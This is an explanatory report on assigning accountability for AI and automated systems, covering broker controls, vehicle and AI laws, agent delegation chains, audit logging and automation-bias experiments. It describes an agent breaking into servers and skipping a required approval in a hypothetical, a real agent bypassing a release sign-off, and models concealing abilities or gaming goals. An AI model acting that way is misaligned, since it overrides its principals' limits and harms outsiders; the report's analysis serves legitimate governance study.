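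In stock trading, a person can't check each order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Rule 15c3-5* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the exchange. The controls must reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. If a broker has set a limit of $2 million and a client's program tries to buy $20 million of shares, the controls block the order.

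The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive authority, so a client can't loosen them. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. People still exercise judgement when they choose the limits, and they have days to think about them. The limits have to be good enough to prevent losses like Knight Capital's, which exceeded $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

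Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes most of the responsibility for a self-driving car away from the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge". A company must take responsibility for whether an authorised car continues to drive safely and legally. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. The government can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation.

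The user-in-charge still has duties, such as making sure the car is insured, and must take over when the car requests it. The car must make the request early enough for that person to take control safely, and must respond safely if nobody does. The Act therefore addresses how long a person needs to intervene, which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't mention. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so it hasn't been tested much yet.

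Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies to restrict an AI agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, and to divide responsibility clearly among staff and suppliers. It also says that people should approve the most important actions, such as payments or changes that are hard to undo, and that companies should check whether this approval remains effective. This guidance would have suited the furniture maker's invoice agent better than the AI Act, which does not cover it. But the framework is voluntary, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

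Governments have agreed much less about weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they decided at a UN conference in Geneva to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. That same month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. In China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such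 agreement in any written statement from the talks. Requiring only that humans be involved is a weak standard, because an officer who approves 200 targets in 15 minutes would meet it.

### Naming a person or naming a company

These rules differ both in whom they identify beforehand and in whom they punish, and the two aren't always the same.

| Rule | Identified before any harm | Who faces the penalty |
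|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The people a deployer assigns to oversee the system | The developer or deployer |
| American lawyers' rules | The lawyer responsible for the work | The lawyer, and sometimes the firm |
| US broker rule | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls | Mainly the broker |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company | Mainly the company |
| Singapore's framework | Whoever the company makes responsible | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

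Naming an individual makes it harder for everyone in an organisation to assume that someone else is checking, and it gives a rejected applicant somebody to write to. But naming someone works only if that person can change something. A lawyer can refuse to sign a brief. Ewa can move one carpenter up the list, but she can't make the developer retrain the system, and she probably can't hire two more people to help her read applications.

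A company can do both of those things, or at least stop buying from that developer, and it can also pay compensation. But an instruction to "the company" may leave no particular person responsible. The broker rule deals with this by requiring a signature from the chief executive, who can authorise spending on better controls. Similarly, the Automated Vehicles Act requires the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the authorities. A chief executive may sign without understanding much about the software, but could have paid for a proper check.

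It would therefore make sense to hold the company accountable and also name a senior person inside it, unless the worker closest to the machine has a professional's freedom to refuse. Scale is the harder problem, because a government can examine the few companies that want to sell self-driving cars in Britain but not every furniture maker that buys office software. The EU has had trouble setting up authorities for high-risk systems alone. Letting each deployer choose its own overseer is much cheaper, which is presumably part of its appeal.

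### Information, authority and time

Critics of such laws usually argue that an overseer without information, authority and time is a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Ben Green also warns, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), that human approval can give false comfort. The evidence on how often people catch a machine's errors comes from experiments, but a reader can check whether the laws require overseers to have information, authority and time.

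On paper, the AI Act does well at giving supervisors information and authority. It requires that Ewa be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and that she have the authority to override it. A company that appointed her and then forbade her to change the ranking would clearly be breaking the law.

It is much less clear how anyone would measure her understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but it doesn't settle what courts in other countries will accept. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has found that companies preparing for Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this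 is enough. Such a chart can show that Ewa is the personnel manager, but not whether she has ever disagreed with the software.

The duty concerning automation bias is also weak because it requires the developer to help Ewa remain aware that she may trust the system too much, but she could be aware of this and still do it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that authorities will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. Even if the developer put a warning on every screen, the furniture maker could still give Ewa one afternoon for 600 applications.

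The largest omission in Articles 14 and 26 is time, although a court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough of it. If Ewa has a full working day of seven and a half hours, she can spend 45 seconds on each application. Spending ten minutes on each would take her more than 13 working days. The company would then save little by using the system, so it has a strong incentive to give her closer to 45 seconds.

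The right to contest a decision makes better use of her time. If 20 of the 595 rejected applicants complain, she can spend an hour on each complaint and finish within three working days, looking at cases where somebody has a reason to think the system went wrong. Applicants who never suspect a mistake won't complain, so she would also need to read some of the other applications, preferably picked at random. This works only where someone can still correct the mistake. Ewa can invite a carpenter to a late interview, but an overseer can't get a payment back from a bankrupt supplier or undo the harm to someone a car has hit.

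So the criticism is strongest where a law expects one person to catch errors as they happen, and weakest for the broker rule, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the critical moment. Green proposes that before public agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that it suits the task and that the human oversight they plan works. For Ewa, that could mean a trial in which she reviews old applications at the speed her job would require, including some that the system is known to have ranked badly. The AI Act doesn't require the furniture maker to run such a trial. Regulators could get some idea of her speed from the logs the company has to keep, if those logs record when she opened each file and when she rejected the applicant.

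## Assigning accountability when agents delegate to agents

Ewa knows which AI system she oversees, because there is only one. But some agents pass parts of their work to other companies' agents, and the person who started the job may never know those agents were involved. If one of them causes damage, several companies will have contributed to it, and each may have records of only its own part.

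### A class that opens at midnight

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers only who should compensate whom when an agent causes harm. IMDA, which also published Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, asked more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff to consider the question. The paper came out on 20 May 2026 and leaves aside criminal and data protection law, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026).

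The group imagined a woman called Alice, who has a personal assistant agent that can operate a web browser. She keeps her phone number and card details in an online document that the assistant can read. Whenever she gives it a new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

Alice tells the assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight, the company that hosts her document is down for maintenance, so the assistant breaks into the company's servers to get it. The break-in causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it considered this a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

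In IMDA's version, the assistant does all this itself, using a browser tool from an outside supplier. Suppose instead that it asks a sub-agent run by a document-retrieval company to fetch the document, and the sub-agent breaks in. The delegation chain now has four links.

| Link | Who gave authority | Who could see | Who could stop it | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to assistant | Alice, on condition that it asks first | The assistant company, and Alice if she is awake | The assistant company, with an approval step the agent can't skip | The assistant company |
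| Assistant to retrieval agent | The assistant, without telling Alice | Each company, from its own records | Either company | Either company, depending on their contract |
| Retrieval agent to browser tool | The retrieval company | The retrieval company, and the tool supplier, which sees clicks but not Alice's instructions | Either of them, for example by blocking certain websites | The retrieval company, and perhaps the tool supplier |
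| Browser tool to server | Nobody | The hosting company, which sees an intruder but not who sent it | The hosting company, though it already had standard security | The hosting company, which is already bearing its own loss |

Alice started the chain, but she couldn't see or stop any of it, and she probably can't afford to cover the hosting company's losses. The developer of the underlying model isn't in the table, though IMDA's group thought model developers have the most control over an agent's basic behaviour.

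A negligence claim would face several problems. The hosting company has no relationship with the assistant company, so a court might hesitate to find that the assistant company owed it a duty of care, since that could mean owing a duty to everyone with a server. The browser tool worked correctly, in that it clicked where the agent told it to. The group also accepted that the break-in could have happened even if every company involved had taken reasonable care.

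Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it seems, because negligence requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it comes about. If a trading agent steals from other people's accounts, its deployer may not have expected theft but should have expected financial losses. It is harder to say whether a company that sells a booking assistant should expect it to damage somebody's servers. Some members of the group argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk. That seems fair to the assistant company. But the same reasoning would also apply to Alice, because the terms of use warned her that the agent might take unexpected actions and made her responsible for them.

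### Hidden information and diverging aims

Economists call the general difficulty with delegation the principal-agent problem. The person who carries out a task may want something different from what the delegator wants, and the delegator may not be able to see what that person knows or does. Delegation goes wrong mainly when both conditions hold, since either alone is usually manageable. A client can stop a builder from skimping on cement by watching him mix it, and doesn't need to watch a builder who cares about the house as much as the client does.

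*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, applies this analysis to chains of AI agents. According to the paper, most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although models have concealed their abilities or behaved strategically in some experiments. An agent's aims can also differ from its user's because a designer specified the goal badly, or because the agent found a way to score well without doing what the designer intended. Alice wanted a place in the class without a burglary, but the assistant pursued only the place.

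A longer chain makes this worse, because agents can leave out part of an instruction each time they pass it on. Alice's condition that the assistant must ask first is only a sentence in a prompt. The assistant might tell the retrieval agent to fetch a document before the class fills up and omit the condition because it seems to have little to do with fetching a document. The retrieval agent could then break in without disobeying any instruction it received.

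Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For an AI agent, these are roughly all the orders that don't set off a safety filter. They want agents to recognise when an order is ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or refer it to a human. That would help if the retrieval agent failed to notice a problem, but it wouldn't have helped with the assistant in IMDA's version, which noticed the problem and went ahead.

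Employers usually deal with the principal-agent problem by watching people more closely or by paying them for results. Paying for results could do serious harm when the work is delegated to AI agents. A retrieval company that is paid only when it delivers the document has a reason to build an agent that keeps trying to get it even after being told that the system is down for maintenance.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest instead that the agent put up a deposit before starting a task and lose it if someone successfully challenges the result. The possible loss would deter the company that owns the agent rather than the agent itself, and only if the deposit were large enough relative to the possible damage. A $1 deposit on a $1 job would do little to prevent a break-in that causes $200,000 in damage.

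Watching more closely is also difficult, partly because the retrieval company may not want to reveal its suppliers to the assistant company, which could then hire them directly.

### Accept the liability or stop and ask

The simplest way to assign liability along a chain is to follow the contracts. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be liable for the whole task to whoever hired it, even if a subcontractor made the mistake. If the retrieval agent's mistake costs the assistant company money, the assistant company claims from the retrieval company, which can then claim from its own supplier, as builders and plumbers already do.

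Alice can't be expected to audit a supplier's supplier, so Tomašev and colleagues add what they call "liability firebreaks". At points fixed in advance, an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user
- stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

In practice, the company behind the agent would accept the liability. One proposal is to have stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider.

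An obvious place for a firebreak in Alice's chain is the moment when the assistant hires the retrieval agent. Suppose a break-in costs $200,000. If one retrieval job in ten million leads to a break-in, accepting liability costs the assistant company an average of two cents a job, and it will probably accept. If the rate is one in 10,000, the average cost is $20 a job. Hardly anyone would pay that to have a document fetched, so the assistant should stop, even though Alice might then miss her class.

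The proposal gives the company a financial reason to find out how dangerous its subcontractors are, but finding out is hard. To be 95% confident that break-ins occur in fewer than one in ten million jobs, the company would need to observe about 30 million jobs without a break-in.

In this case, the proposal also protects Alice, who has lost at most a place in a class, rather than the hosting company and its customers, who have lost far more. They have no contract with the assistant company or the retrieval company, so a promise to insure "the user" would leave them to sue in negligence, with all the difficulties above. The firebreak would have to cover outsiders too, and the company accepting the liability would need enough money or insurance to pay them.

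Stopping to ask has a different weakness, because the agent may not stop. Alice had told her assistant to ask, and it didn't. A member of IMDA's group described a similar real case. An agent fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to approve the release, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. A firebreak that consists only of an instruction could fail in the same way, so the agent must also be unable to continue without approval. But it shouldn't ask about everything, because people who get too many requests start approving them without looking.

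Tomašev and colleagues describe how liability firebreaks would work but report no trial of them.

IMDA's group discussed a version that legislators could impose. Under strict liability, the law could make a defined set of companies liable together, such as the model developer, the assistant company and any deployer. The hosting company could claim from any of them, and the liable companies would argue among themselves about who pays what. The law could also name one company to pay first and recover the money from the others. Unlike a contract between the companies, such a law would protect outsiders.

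Some members worried that companies would avoid a market in which they might have to pay for almost anything, and that careful companies would be treated no better than careless ones. The second worry seems overstated, since a careful company would presumably cause, and pay for, fewer accidents. The group considered capping the amount of liability or restricting it to harm one or two "hops" away. But depending on how the law counted hops, if the assistant company were liable only for harm one hop away, it could protect itself by hiring a retrieval company to stand in between.

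The group recommended none of these options. Singapore's existing product liability laws don't cover losses caused by AI.

### Permissions that shrink and expire

Limiting what an agent can do is a more reliable way to stop it. A signed credential is a digital permission slip that states who issued it, what it allows and when it expires. Anyone who receives it can check mathematically that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

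Alice's assistant might carry a credential that ties it to her and lets it read one document and pay the studio up to $40, until half past midnight. Tomašev and colleagues would require the assistant to issue the retrieval agent a narrower credential rather than hand over its own. The narrower one might let the retrieval agent read the document until ten past midnight but not pay anybody. If the retrieval agent delegated to another agent, that agent's permission would have to be narrower still. A separate rule could govern whether an agent may pass on permissions at all, because an agent that is good at booking classes may be bad at choosing subcontractors.

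If a monitoring system detected something suspicious, it could also revoke the assistant's credential and every permission derived from it. For dangerous tasks, an agent would receive permission only when needed, and perhaps only after a person had approved.

This would show precisely who gave authority for what, which is one of the questions in the table. It would also limit the damage if a criminal tricked an agent into misusing a genuine permission. But the retrieval agent bypassed the hosting company's checks, so a narrow or expired credential would not have stopped it. The credential would mainly help Alice afterwards, by showing that she never authorised a break-in.

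To prevent the break-in, someone would have to enforce the limits on the agent's side, most likely in the browser tool. A tool that could open only the studio's booking page and the link to Alice's document would have given the agent much less to attack. Limits are harder to enforce in a tool that accepts any click, because one click on a point on the screen looks much like another.

Many websites already issue tokens that let a program read someone's calendar for a limited time. Tobin South and colleagues proposed signed delegation tokens for AI agents in 2025, but these cover the moment of authorisation and not everything the agent does afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues present their system of shrinking permissions as a design and don't report testing it on a chain of agents.

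### Rebuilding the chain afterwards

Suppose the hosting company finds out which browser tool the intruder used and wants to know who was behind it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that no agent system can be accountable unless its records let an auditor reconstruct what it did. They propose two measures that are useful for delegation chains:

- **Attribution completeness** is the share of relevant actions for which the records identify everyone in the chain, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it.
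- **Attribution chain depth** is the average number of participants the records identify, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

The full chain for the break-in is the browser tool, the retrieval agent, the assistant and Alice, so the maximum depth is four. Suppose there were ten relevant actions that night. The records trace nine of them all the way to Alice, but for the break-in they stop at the retrieval agent. Completeness is 90%, and the average depth is 3.8 out of 4. The hosting company still can't find out who sent the agent, even though both numbers are high. Auditors would do better to calculate them separately for the most dangerous actions.

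The longer a chain of delegation is, the less likely an auditor is to be able to reconstruct all of it, even when every company keeps good records. If each link has a 98% chance of being recorded, and gaps occur independently, an auditor can fully reconstruct about 90% of chains with five links (0.98⁵), 82% with ten and 67% with 20. For an auditor to reconstruct 99% of five-link chains, companies would have to record each link 99.8% of the time.

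If the gaps tend to coincide, for instance because one outage erases all the records, the figure for five links could be as high as 98%. But gaps may also be concentrated where records are most needed. According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools often leave out retries, fallbacks and handoffs between agents, and the retrieval agent broke in because the normal route had failed.

As well as identifying everyone in the chain, a log must record approvals. Without a field for them, it can contain a million entries and still not show whether the agent asked Alice. Nian and colleagues express this as a small theorem that leaving out one required field makes a rule impossible to check. An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. One common protection is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain of fingerprints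 after it.

The retrieval company may have good reasons not to show outsiders its full logs, such as trade secrets or customers' privacy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each company check its own subcontractor and pass a signed report up the chain. The assistant company would then check how well the retrieval company monitors its subcontractor, perhaps with the help of an outside certifier. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is true or complete. A report that gives only the retrieval time and a quality score could be accurate even if the document was stolen.

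Nian and colleagues tested a checkpoint called Aegis that inspects an agent's actions before they reach its tools. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It also produced signed, tamper-evident records and typically added only 8.3 milliseconds per action, so delay is a poor reason not to keep records. But Aegis reliably recorded only the immediate executor of an action, not the whole chain above it, which matters most when agents delegate.

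Another of their tools, designed for cases where logs are missing, hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it succeeded only 22% to 24% of the time, though other methods reached at most 4%. The tool might help identify which agent wrote a disputed report, but a break-in may leave no text to analyse. All these results come from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

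Even a perfect log doesn't establish who was at fault. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best methods using a language model as a judge identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. In the system the paper proposes, every agent signs its commands and cites the earlier messages that prompted them. After an accident, the system replays events without a particular command to check whether the harm would still have happened.

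The system reports separately on whether someone had a duty, breached it, made a difference and caused a loss. This helps Alice, who might well count as a cause because there would have been no break-in without her request, but who didn't breach any duty. Du and Chen report that their method cut attribution errors about threefold in groups of agents solving maths problems. It also worked on simulated incidents modelled on real robot accidents. The method's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly and that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. That is plausible inside one factory, but Alice's investigators would need to rerun several companies' software and a hosting company's server in the middle of maintenance.

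### The Accountability Horizon

Better records help only if there is a fair way to divide responsibility once the facts are known. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April, prove that for some groups of people and AI agents, no scheme of a certain type can do this. The schemes they consider give every participant, human or AI, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. A legitimate scheme must satisfy four axioms:

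1. Attributability: a participant can have a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: no participant's share can exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it knew and did.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share must reach some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to exactly 1.

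The theorem applies only if a feedback loop contains at least one human and one AI agent, with each participant's output influencing the next. C_min is the smallest such loop, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it. Suppose Alice had stayed awake. She instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the retrieval agent, and the retrieval agent reports straight to Alice, who then adjusts her instructions. If there is no smaller loop, |C_min| is 3.

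The theorem also depends on a measure of autonomy. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A is the lowest of these products. If A is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|, a threshold they call the Accountability Horizon, no scheme satisfies all four axioms. The threshold for Alice's loop of three is 2/3.

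The proof concerns outcomes that arise from the loop itself. Nobody outside the loop affects these outcomes, so by the first axiom nobody outside can have a share of the responsibility. Everyone inside has to predict what at least one fairly autonomous AI agent will do, and Tibebu and Shemtaga show that this limits each participant's foresight to 1 − A. By the second axiom, no share can be larger than that, so the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − A). The fourth axiom says they must add up to 1. If A is 0.7 and the loop has three participants, each can take at most 0.3, for a total of 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. The third axiom isn't needed for the contradiction.

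More auditing can't close the gap, because it doesn't change what anyone could have foreseen at the time. Making the agents more transparent might close it, but only by reducing A.

None of the paper's three initial examples crosses the threshold. A is 0.175 for a hospital system and 0.621 for a trading system, and the threshold for both is about 0.667. The third example, in which AI systems assist elected officials, has no loop of the required kind. The trading system crosses the threshold only when its agents are made more autonomous.

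Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial groups, each with five humans and five AI agents, and found unassigned responsibility in exactly the cases the theorem predicted. This match was almost guaranteed, because they calculated the unassigned share with a formula from the proof. They acknowledge that the tests show only internal consistency, and that someone would still have to estimate autonomy in real deployments.

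### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem has surprisingly little bearing on the original break-in. Alice was asleep, so no human was in a feedback loop with the agents, and Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that systems without such loops can always be governed, however autonomous the agents are. But the foreseeability axiom is a problem even without a loop. If nobody in the chain could have given the break-in more than a one-in-a-million chance, four participants together could take at most four millionths of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1 when the system is below the threshold. That is a large assumption for a rare accident, and it suggests that the foreseeability axiom matters more than the presence of a loop.

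The axiom is also stricter than the law. In negligence, harm must be foreseeable for a company to be liable, but foreseeability doesn't usually limit how much the company owes. A company that carelessly creates a 30% risk of fire normally pays for all the damage if a fire breaks out. Strict and vicarious liability don't require whoever pays to have foreseen anything. Without the second axiom, a court could assign the entire loss to the assistant company and still satisfy the other three axioms, as long as the company's actions contributed to the harm.

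The treatment of who contributed is also weak. In the proof, someone outside the loop has no effect on the critical outcomes. That would exclude the developer that trained the model and the company that released the assistant with weak safeguards, unless they were also in the loop that night. IMDA's group rightly put those companies near the centre of its analysis, because they decided how the agents would behave.

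The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 50% with two participants to 90% with ten, because more people and agents can share the responsibility. This may not make accountability easier in practice, since it can be hard to get an answer from a large group.

Joint liability also avoids the contradiction, because it doesn't require individual shares to add up to 1. Each company is responsible for the whole loss, as under the EU's product liability directive, though the victim collects only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint liability as a precedent for holding groups accountable, and they expect such schemes to work above the threshold.

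So the theorem limits schemes that divide blame among individuals according to what each could foresee. It is a precise version of Matthias's responsibility gap, and a good reason not to look for the exact percentage of blame Alice deserves. The hosting company only needs a defendant who is liable for the whole loss and can afford to pay, and the theorem doesn't prevent the law from providing one.

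## Experiments on people held accountable for automated decisions

A statute or contract can settle who pays for an AI agent's mistake, but not whether knowing this beforehand makes that person more careful. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether accountability has this effect on people using cockpit computers.

### Students in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how much people miss when an automated system monitors instruments for them. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments never were.

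The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other cases, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of these cases, and only one student in the group never did.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. A company would be right to keep such an aid and look for a way to catch the remaining errors. Teaching people to distrust it might not be enough, because these students already underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

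Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability instead, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to answer for their speed, or for how well they followed the target, did not reduce errors. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that accountability also improved the students' overall performance.

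So what people are held accountable for seems to matter. If the finance director asks Maria every evening why suppliers are still waiting for their money, she is being held accountable for speed.

The effect was weaker in professionals. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had imposed it, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. That comparison was not randomised, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel accountable. Having to explain themselves to a researcher may not have added much to the accountability pilots already had in their ordinary work, where they had licences and passengers to think about.

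Other experiments are small, but their results are consistent with the student study. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, except among those who were held accountable.

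Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three closely related measures out of 11: how much people shared, their own score and the partner's score. They didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was meant to measure accountability itself.

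Wilkins also cites Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability between people. They found that accountability usually works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience. Maria knows her audience quite well and could probably guess which explanation the finance director would accept.

### Checking a language model's work

Most of these experiments used aids that flashed a warning or an instruction. A language model produces paragraphs or code, which are harder to check against a gauge.

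*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared people who learned programming with only an AI to people who also had a human partner. When partners could see each other's prompts to the AI, they felt most responsible for understanding its suggestions before using them, and one participant said that knowing her partner could see her prompts made her more careful. People with partners also submitted a smaller share of AI-written code, but some of that reduction may have come from the partner's help with writing code rather than from being watched. The reduction also doesn't show that they found more of the AI's mistakes.

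Workers in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria described something similar in interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). A sales and marketing lead said they still had to find sources to defend the AI's answer even when it looked right. This may explain why accountability would help, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

Merely reminding people that they are responsible seems to do less. In an experiment with an AI-based dashboard, decision makers checked more when told about possible system errors, but not when told that the decision was their responsibility. General warnings can fail too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much people relied on its diagnostic advice. The paper distinguishes such reminders from cues that direct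 people to the riskier parts of an answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more success with warnings, in experiments where some participants were told what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

Putting someone's name in a register is closer to giving them a reminder than to any of these more specific forms of help. If the furniture maker wants Maria to catch wrong payments, labeling 12 of her 200 payments "similar supplier name" would probably help more than adding another paragraph to her job description.

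### Experts who give up a right answer

Many trained people don't reliably notice a machine's errors, which adds weight to Ben Green's warning that human approval can give false comfort. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, illustrates this with an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

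Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that relied on its most experienced radiologists to correct this AI would still have let through more than half of its errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which seems much more reassuring. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds after seeing the AI's estimate about whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a right answer in the other 38, which are the 7% counted as automation bias.

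The results of the two experiments are more similar than they look, because that 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. In the mammogram experiment, the AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so a drop of 37 percentage points among very experienced radiologists means that they lost a right answer in about 11% of all the later cases, compared with about 18% for inexperienced radiologists.

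Time pressure did not make the tumour experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, it seemed to make their estimates worse. That is slightly encouraging for people who have to work quickly, though these experts had formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's. Maria sees the agent's match first and may never form her own opinion.

Low stakes may explain some automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias gave experts tasks that matched their work.

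This indirectly supports accountability, since people with something to lose seem to check more. But expertise was not randomly assigned, and experts also know more than online workers, which might explain the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states only that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Scepticism about AI doesn't offer much protection either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, whatever they thought of the AI's reliability. This result, like that of the students with the flight simulator, suggests that people can doubt a machine and still follow it, which is a problem for the AI Act's rule on automation bias.

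### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

In all these experiments, a person checks a machine's answer, but a manager who hands work to an agent also decides what to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask machines to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans each watched ten rolls of a die. They earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six each time would pay 60 cents, while honest reports would pay 35 cents on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them.

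| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People who cheated by writing explicit rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a two. People who set the dial towards profit could leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. They got very similar results from a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

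The dial may exaggerate the effect, however. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so a random choice would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. People who thought they were being asked to balance two goals might have chosen the middle without meaning to cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The difference between acting personally and writing rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, doesn't depend on the dial.

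The experiment measures cheating, and a weaker sense of responsibility is only one possible explanation for it. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. The die-roll results are consistent with Cummings's 2006 suggestion that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their actions, but they do not prove it.

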